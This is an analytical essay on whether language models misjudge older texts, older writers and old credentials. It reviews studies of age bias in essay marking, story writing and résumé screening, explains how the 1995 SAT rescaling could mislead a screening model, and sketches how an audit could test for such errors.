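All six models scored sixteenth-century months too cold, and five of them scored late nineteenth-century months too warm. The differences are 0.6 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, which is large enough to create a false warming trend if someone used the scores to compare centuries. For individual reports, though, the era explains at most about 5% of the variation in a model's errors over the whole period to 2000.

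The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all given the same reports. If the 60 reports from the 1500s happened to be unusually gloomy, every model's results would shift in the same direction. The models' errors are large enough that chance alone could plausibly change the difference between two groups of 60 by about 0.3 points.

Creanga and Dinu think the models apply present-day assumptions about a warmer world. They removed explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the reports and ran four of the models again. The trend hardly changed, which they take as evidence that the models weren't inferring the era from the text. But the reports kept their old spelling, such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow), and the dating experiments show that a large model can often date a text from its wording alone. The models may have identified the period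 from the language and then assumed that the sixteenth century was cold.

Changed meanings could also explain the errors. Creanga and Dinu point out that people in 1550 may have meant something different by a severe frost or a mild winter. They didn't test human readers on the same reports, so a historian without special training might make the same errors.

The weather scores confirm that models can misjudge the content of old documents, and that the error varies by century. They don't show whether a model would rate the writing too low, because they rate the weather described rather than the quality of the prose. A model could mark down the Commission's passage for scanning errors, for the word "Oriental", or because it misread "Orientalists", but no experiment has measured how much any of these would lower the score.

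## Older writers and stereotypes about age

A document can be new even though its writer is old. Suppose two students, aged 72 and 24, submit essays on the same question in December 2026, and an evaluator model marks both. Neither essay has scanning errors or obsolete spelling, and the prompt doesn't give the writers' ages. Age could still affect the marks if the older student writes differently, or if the model infers that the writer is old and applies a stereotype.

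### Habits from youth and changes over a lifetime

Some differences between older and younger writers come from when they learned to write. Many people who learned on typewriters still put two spaces after a full stop, while people who grew up with text messages often leave the full stop out. Other differences develop with age. Vocabulary usually keeps growing for decades, and someone who retires from an office stops using much of its jargon.

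A single snapshot can't separate the two. Suppose that in 2026, writers aged 70 use six semicolons per 1,000 words and writers aged 30 use two. The older group may have used six all their lives, or they may have used two in 1986 and gradually acquired the rest. Let $A$ be a writer's age, $B$ the year of birth and $T$ the year of writing. If semicolon use changes by $a$ for each year of age and by $b$ for each later year of birth, then, because $B = T - A$,

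$$y = k + aA + bB = (k + bT) + (a - b)A$$

Within one year $T$ is fixed, so the data determine only $a - b$, which is 0.1 here. Change over a lifetime alone ($a = 0.1$, $b = 0$) fits exactly as well as generational habit alone ($a = 0$, $b = -0.1$). Comparing the 30-year-olds of 1986 with the 70-year-olds of 2026 helps because it follows one generation through life. But everybody's writing may have changed in between, for example because software began correcting punctuation.

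If older people keep the writing habits of their youth, their writing today resembles text from the 1970s. Under the training hypothesis, adding such text to the training data should then help a model handle their writing. If the habits come with age itself, text from the 1970s will help much less, unless older people wrote it.

Differences between older and younger writers are hard to detect in short texts. *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (2022) trained multilingual BERT, an early language model, to tell from a Trustpilot review whether the writer was under 35 or over 45. The model scored about 60 out of 100 on average across five countries, compared with about 50 for guessing.

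### Taggers that did better on older writers

The best-known result on this subject concerns part-of-speech taggers, which are much simpler programs than language models and label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. According to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) found that taggers trained on standard collections such as the Penn Treebank did better on texts by older authors. The most widely used part of the Penn Treebank consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, so the training text was already 26 years old in 2015.

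A part-of-speech tagger learns from examples which label a word usually has in a given position, so its mistakes come from writing that departs from those examples, not from stereotypes about old people. A tagger trained on a financial newspaper, where "like" is mostly a preposition or a verb, may mislabel the word when a reviewer writes "I was like, no way."

*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) treats the tagger's age gap as selection bias, meaning that the people who wrote the training text differ from the people whose text the tagger later processes. It also cites a 2018 experiment that removed the gap with adversarial training, in which a second program predicts the writer's age from the tagger's internal data and the tagger is trained to make that prediction fail.

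If resemblance to the training data explains the older writers' advantage, newer data should reverse it. A tagger trained on social media posts from 2015 ought to do better on younger writers. But the advantage may instead come from formality, since newspaper prose is formal and edited as well as old, and older reviewers may write more formally. In that case, a tagger trained on newspapers from 2015 would still do better on older writers, and only a change in the kind of text would reverse the result.

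Results by date of text tend to fit the hypothesis. *A Comparative Analysis of Word Segmentation, Part-of-Speech Tagging, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) tested software on Chinese sources from 1900 to 1950. Traditional tools, trained mainly on modern text, did better on sources from after 1920, with F1 scores close to 90% for splitting text into words. Large language models showed a smaller gap between the earlier and later sources. Written Chinese was moving from the classical language towards everyday speech in those years, so the later texts are also closer to the modern language that all these systems handle best.

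### Looking for the reversal in newer models

In *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested 17 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, on 3,085 sentences with the last word missing. One sentence, about a character who has waited three hours, ended with "whined and started to", and half of the people who completed it wrote "cry". The 307 participants had reported their age, gender, race and education. The researchers divided them in two on each trait, splitting age at 38, which gave 16 groups. They then measured how often a model's first guess was among a group's most common answers.

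The reversal did not appear clearly. The models were worst at predicting young non-white men, and they also did poorly with older white people. They best matched white men under 40 with less education, according to the University of Copenhagen (2021).

The gaps between groups were moderate. The share of matching first guesses ranged from 50.6% to 54.3% for the largest GPT-2 model and from 31.6% to 41.7% for ELECTRA, a small model. The groups had between 2 and 51 members, and only 47 participants were non-white, so a few unusual people could change the ranking. Groups also differed in how often their members gave the most popular answer overall, so a model that had learned the popular answers would match some groups better for that reason alone.

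Reviews offer a closer comparison with the tagger experiment, because Hovy and Søgaard also used text from Trustpilot. *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* reports how well multilingual BERT identified a review's sentiment (negative, neutral or positive, going by the star rating) and its topic. These are its F1 scores:

| Country | Sentiment, under 35 | Sentiment, over 45 | Topic, under 35 | Topic, over 45 |
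| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 62.7 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 52.2 |
| France | 59.6 | 57.4 | 52.0 | 47.1 |
| Germany | 52.6 | 55.0 | 60.1 | 55.3 |
| United Kingdom | 63.8 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| United States | 57.7 | 57.9 | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| Average | 59.3 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 57.2 |

Older writers no longer have an advantage on sentiment. On topics, younger writers lead by three points on average, although older writers lead in Britain. Both age groups had the same number of reviews on each topic, so subject matter doesn't explain the lead. But the study seems to have trained a separate classifier for each group. If it did, the scores measure whose reviews are easier to classify, not which group a single shared model would favour.

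The researchers also trained the model further on reviews labelled with the writer's age. Most of the improvement came from the additional reviews, and the age labels added little.

#### Sentences about being old

Sentiment tools can also score a sentence differently depending on its words for age. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a blog community of older adults and replaced these words with "young", "younger" or "youngest". They ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. They report that the "young" versions were 66% more likely to get a positive score, but that negative scores did not change significantly.

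The 66% figure probably doesn't apply to all 15 tools. The statistical model adjusts separately for tools that learn from labelled examples instead of looking words up in a scored dictionary. If the model is coded in the usual way, the ratio of positive to neutral scores is 1.66 for dictionary tools and 1.66 × 0.59, or about 0.98, for the others, which is almost no bias. The bias would then come mostly from dictionaries that score "young" more positively than "old".

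This experiment didn't vary the writer's age, but people in their seventies write about being old more often than people in their twenties do, so a tool that scores the word "old" negatively will tend to give older people's posts lower scores. Díaz and colleagues also trained a sentiment model on a selected part of a Twitter collection and cut the age bias to about a tenth. This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of training data can cause this kind of bias.

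### Marks by the writer's true age

*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the evening-class example. The researchers had language models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, mark essays from a Cambridge exam for learners of English. The collection contains 2,466 essays and records the candidates' ages. For each essay, the researchers subtracted the model's score from the human examiners' score. This difference is the error used in the definition of temporal skew, with its sign reversed. They then compared the average difference for younger and older candidates, adjusting for essay type and model.

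Open and closed models did not differ significantly in how fairly they treated the two age groups, but both kinds could still share the same bias.

We can infer little about a 72-year-old from this result, because "old" in this study means 26 or over. Candidates aged 24 and 27 fall into different groups but learned to write in much the same period. If most of the "old" group were in their late twenties or thirties, even a strong bias against people over 60 could fail to show up in the average.

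The reference scores are also rough. The examiners gave each candidate one combined score for two pieces of writing, so an essay's reference score partly reflects a different essay. Across the study's two essay collections, the best models' scores differed from the human scores by an average of about 16 points out of 100. Errors that large make a small age gap hard to detect, though they don't create one by themselves. If the examiners were harsher on older candidates, a model that copied their scores would appear fair.

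No published study appears to compare how a language model marks older and younger writers for work of equal quality. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) lists the learner's age among the details that its prompts leave out. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether writing style alone changes a mark, and cites earlier findings that models pick up clues to a writer's background from style. Such clues could bias marks by age, but the paper's experiment doesn't link any style to age.

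### Stories about older people

The evidence on how models portray older people is much better. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B for 500-word stories on 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking and making friends. Each prompt specified "an older adult", "a younger adult" or just "a person". Three runs of each prompt on each model produced 594 stories. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, recorded the main character's age, who solved the problem and who helped.

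When the prompt specified only "a person", the median age of the main character was 30. It was 23 in the stories for younger adults and 72 in those for older adults. Only 6% of the characters in the "person" stories were between 40 and 59, an age range that includes about a third of American adults. Just 15 of these 198 stories had a main character of 60 or over, and Gemini wrote all 15. Gemini also named 64 of its 66 older characters Arthur.

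Older characters had often lost a spouse or friends. They tended to use technology to stay independent, while younger characters used it to try something new. A younger person helped in about 55% of the stories about older adults, and someone of the same age helped in only 8%. Some helpers took over decisions, as in one story where a refrigerator locks the protein drawer for its owner's protection. Even flattering stories could present competence as surprising, as in the line about Margaret that gives the paper its title.

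Older characters solved the central problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger characters. This gap would probably have been statistically significant if all the stories had been independent. But three runs of the same prompt produce similar stories, so the researchers grouped them in the analysis and found no significant difference.

The prompt's wording is a weakness. A story "for an older adult" could mean a story for an older reader, and the vague words "younger" and "older" may have pushed the characters' ages apart. Some of the ages are also guesses, because only 24% of the "person" stories stated one. The median age in those stories was still 30.

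These stereotypes could well come from the training text, but it isn't obvious that recent text is the cause. Sojib and colleagues cite an analysis of two centuries of American English in which portrayals of older people became more negative over time. If that trend is real, a model trained on more text from the 1800s might write kinder stories about old age. They also cite a 2025 comparison in which language models expressed less hostility towards older people than humans did, but about as much of the protective attitude that assumes older people need help.

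### Messages for older people

In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) studied 50-word messages that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote for specific age groups. The messages urged people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. Islam concludes that messages for younger people stressed competence and energy, while those for older people stressed warmth and tradition.

The figures support only part of this. In the simpler of two experiments, the prompt gave just an age group, a gender and a position on energy. Islam counted words from lists for each trait and calculated how strongly each trait was associated with each age group, with higher numbers meaning a stronger association:

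| Model and trait | 18–24 | 25–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, competence | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3, competence | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Large 2.1, competence | 0.5 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, warmth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3, warmth | 2.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| Mistral Large 2.1, warmth | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o used competence words most for people over 65, and no model used them most for the youngest group. Warmth peaked at 45 to 64 in all three models. This experiment had only 48 messages, so each number in the table comes from four messages, or about 200 words. The numbers also look wrong. Each is supposed to compare one age group with the other three combined, so a trait can't be far more common in every group than in the others, but every number in both of GPT-4o's rows is well above 1.

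The link between age and tradition has better support. The prompts for the larger experiment's 1,320 messages added a theme and an American region. Islam measured whether the nouns most typical of each age group were closer in meaning to words such as "future" and "creative" or to words such as "heritage" and "custom". A positive score means closer to the first set. The scores for people aged 18 to 24 were 0.07 for GPT-4o, 0.02 for Llama and 0.05 for Mistral, and those for people over 65 were −0.12, −0.11 and −0.05. The word "senior" was among the typical nouns for the oldest group in all three models and may account for some of the difference. Messages for the youngest group were also less formal than those for every other group.

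Part of this may be ordinary tact, since a campaigner writing to pensioners might well mention grandchildren. Mentioning them becomes a stereotype when the model writes to pensioners about nothing else.

### Why a stereotyped story doesn't predict a mark

When a model is asked to write a story about an older adult, the prompt gives the person's age and almost nothing else, so the model fills in the rest from its associations with that age. A model grading an essay predicts the mark from the complete text, so it can have strong associations with old age that hardly affect the marks it gives.

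For a stereotype to change the 72-year-old's mark, the model would have to infer the writer's age and then judge the same words differently because of it. If knowing that a writer was old lowered an essay's mark by one, a style that raised the model's estimated probability that the writer is old from 50% to 60% would lower the expected mark by only a tenth. The weak results on guessing age from reviews suggest that the inference is often uncertain, although a long essay that mentions a first job in 1972 would reveal that the writer is old.

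The stereotype that old people have difficulty learning could bias a model's judgment in either direction. The model might mark an older student down, or it might rate a good essay more highly because the essay is better than the stereotype predicts. In the label experiments, most judges favoured the author described as old.

Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction between the stereotypes a model has learned and how well it handles the language of different groups. A model can handle a group's language poorly without having learned stereotypes about that group. For example, an evaluator might mark down the 72-year-old's essay for its double spaces and semicolons without inferring the writer's age.

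## Old credentials and older job candidates

Most people list their graduation year on a résumé, so an evaluator can usually work out an applicant's age, whereas it can only guess the age of an essay's writer. The year also determines what the grade beside it means. An evaluator screening applicants can therefore misread an old credential, or read it correctly and still hold the applicant's age against them. Researchers have tested for the second error but hardly at all for the first.

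### How a credential changes its meaning

Degree classes and American college grades have mostly drifted upwards over decades, but other credentials change on a single date. A was the top grade in A levels, the exams that English students take at 18, until the exam boards added A* in 2010. An A was therefore the best possible result in 1995 but not in 2015.

Number grades can mislead more than letter grades. In the Certificate of Secondary Education (CSE), which many English 16-year-olds took between 1965 and 1987, grade 1 was the highest grade and counted as a pass in the harder O level exam. The GCSE replaced both exams in 1988, and since 2017 its lowest grade has been 1. An evaluator that reads an older candidate's "Mathematics, grade 1" on the current scale will mistake the top CSE grade for the lowest GCSE grade.

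Some qualifications change their name but not their content. Most American law schools replaced the Bachelor of Laws with the Juris Doctor during the 1960s. A model that ranks degrees by title might place an older lawyer's bachelor's degree below a younger lawyer's doctorate, although both are the same first professional degree.

Technical certificates often expire, but an older one can still be valid after a newer one has lapsed. CompTIA, which certifies computer technicians, gave lifetime validity to the A+ certificates it issued until the end of 2010. Later ones expire after three years unless the holder renews them. A certificate from 2010 is therefore still valid, while one from 2015 may not be. Even so, the 2010 certificate is weak evidence that its holder can repair a computer made this year.

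Changes are easiest to catch when they alter the form of the result. The GRE, an exam for graduate school, moved from a 200–800 scale to a 130–170 scale in 2011, so a 600 must be from the old scale. When the SAT's scale changed in 1995, its sections kept the 200–800 range, so a score alone doesn't show which scale it comes from.

### Reading an old SAT score on the new scale

The College Board, which runs the SAT, set the original scale so that students tested in 1941 averaged 500 on each section. By the early 1990s, a much larger and more varied group took the test, and the averages were well below 500, especially in the verbal section. In April 1995 the Board moved to a "recentered" scale, on which the class of 1990 would have averaged about 500 in both sections. The class of 1995 averaged 428 in verbal on the old scale and 504 on the new one, so someone unaware of the change could mistake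 the 76-point difference for improvement.

The Board published a table for converting individual scores. The last column here shows the model's error, defined earlier as the given score minus the deserved one, if it reads the old score as a new one.

| Section | Old score | Same performance on the new scale | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal | 500 | 580 | −80 |
| Verbal | 600 | 670 | −70 |
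| Verbal | 700 | 760 | −60 |
| Maths | 500 | 520 | −20 |
| Maths | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Maths | 700 | 690 | +10 |

Suppose one applicant took the test in 1990 and scored 600 in each section, for a total of 1200. Another took it in 1996 and scored 640 in verbal and 600 in maths, for a total of 1240. On the new scale, the older applicant's scores become 670 in verbal and 600 in maths. That total of 1270 is 30 points higher than the younger applicant's, although the older applicant's original total was 40 points lower.

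The evaluator's error is −70 for the older applicant and zero for the younger one, so the skew is −70. The effect is recency bias, but it involves no dislike of older people or old things, and an instruction to ignore age would not fix it.

A flat bonus for old scores wouldn't fix it either, because the correction is large in verbal, small for average maths scores and slightly negative for high ones. The bonus would overcompensate an engineer whose strength was maths. The test has also changed since then. Between 2005 and 2016 the total was out of 2400, and the redesigned test of 2016 came with another conversion table, so a score from 1990 needs two conversions before anyone can compare it with one from 2026.

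A current model can probably explain the 1995 change to SAT scoring when asked. When it screens applicants, though, it has to recognize a score from before April 1995 without being prompted, and many résumés give no test date. The stakes are modest for the SAT, since few people in their fifties list their scores, but the same problem arises with any grade whose scale changed while its label stayed the same.

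### When a model scores résumés it wrote itself

The largest study of applicants' ages found higher scores for older people. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Most prompts gave the applicant one of 16 female or 16 male names. Every prompt asked for a date of birth, a graduation date, the total years of relevant experience and a list of skills. The model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100 for its quality and fit with the job title.

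The correlation between age and score was 0.27, so age accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. Some of that may come from the mix of jobs, because the 54 occupations included both art student and chief executive officer. Among résumés with the same occupation and name, each additional year of age went with 0.04 more points. At that rate, an applicant 30 years older would score 1.2 points higher, which is small on a 100-point scale but could reorder applicants with almost equal scores.

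Each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Older women still scored higher than younger women, and young women scored higher than young men, so the bias in the title of Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* exists only in comparison with older men. The disadvantage for women was clearer when the model wrote the résumés. Those with female names described people who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with male names.

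Stanford University also reports that older men got the highest ratings even when their résumés were "based on the same initial information" as women's. That information was the prompts, which differed only in the name. The résumés generated from them also differed in age and experience, so the scoring model wasn't comparing a man and a woman with the same record.

The same problem affects the main result. The model chose each applicant's experience and skills as well as their age, and an applicant born in 1970 would normally have a longer career than one born in 1998. The analysis adjusted for occupation and name but not for experience. A screener that ignored birth dates and rewarded experience, as many employers would want, could therefore produce the same correlation.

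Using the same model to write and score the résumés adds another difficulty, which Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe in their own design for résumé audits, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A measured bias may reflect the model's preference for its own writing. This matters if the preference raises some scores more than others. GPT-4o mini may have written fuller and more polished résumés for older people, and then rewarded the polish. Yashwant and colleagues recommend that one model write the résumés and a model from a different family score them.

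Guilbeault and colleagues also looked for the gender pattern in the language that models learn from the web. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, they measured how closely each of 3,495 social roles was associated with men and with old age. The two associations correlated at 0.87, although American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. Training text is a plausible source of that distortion, but the age of the text doesn't explain it, because the pages that linked men with seniority were recent.

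### Agreement with general statements about age

If language models simply favoured older workers, they should agree that older workers are better. *BiasLab* tested this with two statements: that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and the reverse. Ten models each responded to both statements 30 times in each of 12 languages. Strong agreement counted as +2 and strong disagreement as −2. The overall lean is the average for the first statement minus the average for the second, divided by two, so a negative value indicates a lean towards older workers.

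| Model | Agreement that younger is better | Agreement that older is better | Overall lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | −0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.92 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | −0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | −0.77 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | +0.07 |

Nine of the ten models leaned towards older workers; the exception was MiMo V2 Flash. Only Llama 4 Maverick agreed on average that older workers were better. Gemini 3 Flash was almost neutral on that statement, and the other eight models disagreed with both it and the matching statement about younger workers. For most of the nine, the lean towards older workers means only that they rejected the statement about younger workers more firmly than the one about older workers.

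This differs from the paper's account, which says that most models endorse the statement in favour of older workers and that Llama 4 Maverick rejects both statements. The paper's scoring formula reverses the sign of answers to the second statement before averaging. The published averages add up to the overall scores only if the authors had already reversed those answers, so the table above restores their original signs. The paper's interpretation of its results on four-day weeks and on AI in hiring agrees with the table.

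Rejecting both statements is sensible, since neither is true of organisations in general, but it is little evidence of how a model would screen applicants. The statements mention age explicitly and call for a judgment about a whole group, and developers train models to be careful with such claims. In a screening prompt, the only sign of age may be a graduation year, listed alongside skills, job titles and an instruction to pick someone.

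Researchers have found the same gap with other kinds of bias. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bai and others in which models that passed explicit tests of bias still followed stereotypes when comparing two candidates. It also cites an experiment in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic job details.

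### Changing only the graduation year

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) is an audit that separates age from experience by changing only the graduation year and name on an applicant's profile. It tested ten open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, all released in 2025 or later. Each prompt contained a vacancy and two short profiles, and the model had to choose which applicant to interview. Each profile listed a name, a current job title, five skills, and a bachelor's degree with its subject, university and graduation year.

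The researchers drew realistic titles, degrees and skills from large collections of job advertisements and online profiles, and built ten prompts for each of 76 occupations. In each prompt they varied one of the two profiles, combining a name that suggested a black or white man or woman with a graduation year that implied an age of either 22 to 35 (2013 to 2026) or 45 to 58 (1990 to 2003). Each model received every version 20 times, half the time with the varied profile first, for a total of 121,600 choices per model.

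All ten models chose the older version less often. The gap ranged from 1.2 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 to 12.7 for GLM 4. The researchers also tested the base version of each model, before developers taught it to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer (post-training). This table gives the age gap in rounded percentage points. The skill weight measures how strongly the base model's choices followed the match between an applicant's skills and the vacancy.

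| Model | Skill weight, base | Age gap, base | Age gap after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.23 | −3 | −1 |
| GLM 4 | 2.22 | −6 | −13 |
| Falcon H1 | 1.92 | −4 | −2 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 1.71 | 0 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.30 | −5 | −9 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.59 | −2 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.30 | −1 | −2 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0.20 | 0 | −5 |
| Moonlight | 0.06 | 0 | −5 |
| Granite 4 | 0.03 | 0 | −10 |

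On average, the gap was 2.1 points in the base models and grew by 3.6 points with post-training. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the bias worse. For Olmo 3, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, they traced the change to the first step of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers. The gap grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points in that step and barely changed afterwards.

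This counts against the hypothesis that mostly recent training text causes the bias, because base models have already been trained on nearly all of that text. But the table suggests that the hypothesis could still be partly right. The five models at the bottom hardly used the applicants' skills before post-training, so they were choosing almost at random and had little chance to show a preference. Their average gap grew by about 5 points, compared with only about 2 points for the five models at the top, which already followed skills. Two of those top models improved. Some of the growth may therefore come from a preference that the models had already learned but could apply only once they started using the profiles properly.

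#### What an old graduation year implies

Changing the graduation year changes more than the applicant's apparent age. Because the job title stays the same, a senior project engineer who graduated in 2015 seems to be advancing, while one who graduated in 1992 has taken 34 years to reach the same level. A recruiter with no prejudice about age might draw the same conclusion. The model may also treat a computer science degree from 1992 as out of date, or predict that the applicant will want more money than the job pays.

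Other features of the test make these explanations less convincing. The models preferred the younger versions even though an early graduation year implies experience, which should help, and even though some of the younger profiles were implausible. Because the researchers picked ages at random, a new graduate could have a senior title.

*PopResume* (2026) distinguishes gaps in hiring outcomes that run through job-relevant qualifications, which the law may permit, from gaps that run through proxies for a protected trait, which it doesn't. A graduation year belongs to both categories because it is evidence of experience and of how recent someone's training is, but also a proxy for age. To separate these effects, an audit would have to state the experience and recent training on each profile, so that the year added only information about age.

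#### Why the studies disagree

The preference for younger applicants in this audit seems to contradict both the scores from GPT-4o mini and the lean in *BiasLab*. The studies used different models, but that probably doesn't fully explain the contradiction. Models from Mistral, Zhipu and Moonshot leaned slightly towards older workers on the general statements in *BiasLab*, while different models from the same companies chose older applicants 5 to 13 points less often in the audit.

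A simpler explanation is that age came with different information in each study. In the GPT-4o mini study, older applicants' résumés showed longer careers. In the earlier label experiments, an older author may have seemed more knowledgeable. In the audit, an earlier year came with no additional achievements. Models may reward experience when it is shown and mark down an early date when no added experience comes with it. No study has tested this by varying experience and date independently.

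A bias that shows up in one kind of output may also be absent or reversed in another. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 résumés in versions that differed only in signs of gender and ethnicity, and asked for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. The salary estimates were 1% to 3% higher for men, but the job lists hardly differed. In the graduation-year audit, most models chose women slightly more often than men. The three studies of age also used different kinds of output, namely a score, a degree of agreement and a choice.

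Bone and colleagues repeated their test, asking for a rating of one applicant from 1 to 10 instead of a choice. Post-training lowered the ratings of older applicants by 0.075 points relative to younger ones. The direction was the same, but a difference that small would matter only between applicants who were nearly tied.

#### The size of the effect

In the main test, name and graduation year together explained only 1.6% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, compared with 16.5% for how well the applicant matched the job. A well-qualified older applicant would usually beat a poorly qualified younger one.

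But small biases add up when many employers use similar models. Among the older versions of applicants, 20.1% were chosen less than half the time by at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5% of the younger versions. A person rejected by one biased recruiter can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if the next firm's software has the same bias.

Human recruiters are a flawed standard of comparison here. Keita and colleagues cite a review of hiring experiments from 2005 to 2020, which found discrimination against older candidates at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

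The audit is the best available evidence about age, although it covers mid-sized open models and very short profiles. It doesn't test old credentials. The profiles name a degree but give no grade, so the models never had to interpret a grade from an old scale. The claim that language models misjudge old credentials is plausible, but as of December 2026, no published audit appears to have tested it by varying the era of a credential while keeping its real value fixed.

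### Building pairs with a known right answer

Such a test needs applicants whose correct ranking is known, as in the résumé pairs that Castleman and colleagues built. They have a model write a résumé with exactly the qualifications that a job advertisement requires. They remove one, two or three of these to make a weaker candidate, or add the same number of preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. To make an equal candidate, they reword the résumé and change only the signs of gender or ethnicity.

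A sound screener has to pass two tests. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which it picks the stronger candidate:

$$\text{criterion validity} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the model picks the stronger candidate}}{\text{all unequal pairs}}$$

Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose.

The nine models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, had more trouble picking the stronger candidate than one might expect. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83% to 90% of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44% to 50%. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were right 98% to 99% of the time. When most models erred, they nearly always failed to choose rather than choosing the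 weaker candidate. When the candidates were equally qualified, most models still picked one more than 10% of the time, sometimes giving false reasons such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) makes similar edits to 210 résumés and tests four newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models judge each résumé individually, on the principle that one with every required qualification should at least reach the shortlist. That format would also suit tests of expired or renamed certificates. For example, if a job requires a valid A+ certificate, a résumé with one from 2010 should pass.

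#### Applying the method to old scores

Castleman and colleagues tested gender and ethnicity, not age or era. Their method needs one adjustment for credentials, because a graduation year is neither relevant nor irrelevant on its own. The adjustment is to treat a grade and its year as a single qualification, so that "600 in verbal, 1990" and "670 in verbal, 1996" count as the same attribute written in two ways.

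Swapping graduation years to test for bias works on profiles without grades. On a résumé with a first-class degree, though, changing 2020 to 1975 makes the applicant more impressive, because firsts were much rarer then. A model that rated both versions equally would seem unbiased but would have failed to account for that rarity. To keep merit constant, the tester has to change the grade along with the year.

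The official conversions give pairs like these for a job that asks for SAT scores. The last column shows which one a model would choose if it compared the scores without converting them.

| Older applicant (1990) | Newer applicant (1996) | Right choice | Choice by bare numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 verbal | 670 verbal | Neither | Newer |
| 600 verbal | 640 verbal | Older | Newer |
| 600 verbal | 700 verbal | Newer | Newer |
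| 700 maths | 690 maths | Neither | Older |

The third pair catches the opposite error, favoring old credentials indiscriminately. Yashwant and colleagues point out that a screener could pass an audit by raising the score of everyone in a group, unless the audit also includes people who ought to lose. A model that gave every old credential a bonus would do well on the second pair but might fail the third. Another mistake to avoid appears in their own example corpus, where every version with an older applicant also changes something else, such as gender or disability, so a difference in ranking could not be attributed to age.

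With enough pairs, the skew can be read from two error rates. Let $O_{\text{new}}$ be the share of pairs with a stronger older applicant in which the model fails to choose that applicant, and $O_{\text{old}}$ the same share for pairs in which the newer applicant is stronger. Then

$$\text{skew towards the newer applicant} = O_{\text{new}} - O_{\text{old}}$$

A weak model that often fails to choose will have two high rates and a difference near zero. A model that reads every score on the current scale will have a large positive difference on the verbal pairs.

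The method works only where a trustworthy conversion exists, as it does for the SAT. There is no such conversion from a 1975 degree class to a 2020 one, because nobody can say how a particular student would have done under the later rules. A test could instead give each graduate's rank in their year, such as tenth out of a hundred, though few real résumés do so. Real résumés are also harder to read than constructed ones. When Castleman and colleagues tried their test on anonymised résumés from Reddit, criterion validity fell by 9 points on average.

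### Graduation years in age discrimination law

In the United States, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers and applicants aged 40 and over. The law treats a graduation year differently from an age. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an employer who acts on a factor that merely correlates with age, in that case years of service, does not necessarily discriminate by age. An employer who uses such a factor as a proxy for age may well be discriminating. It is hard to establish that a language model uses graduation years this way, since nobody wrote down a rule about them and the model's stated reasons may omit them.

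Workers can also challenge a practice that harms older people more than younger ones, even if the employer didn't intend it to. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2005, but it let employers defend a practice based on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have since held that job applicants, the people most affected by screening software, cannot bring these claims.

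The leading case on job-screening software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which Derek Mobley says that Workday's tools led to his rejection from more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 the court preliminarily certified the age claims as a collective action, allowing other applicants aged 40 or over whom the system had rejected since September 2020 to join the case. The court did not decide at that stage whether the software discriminated.

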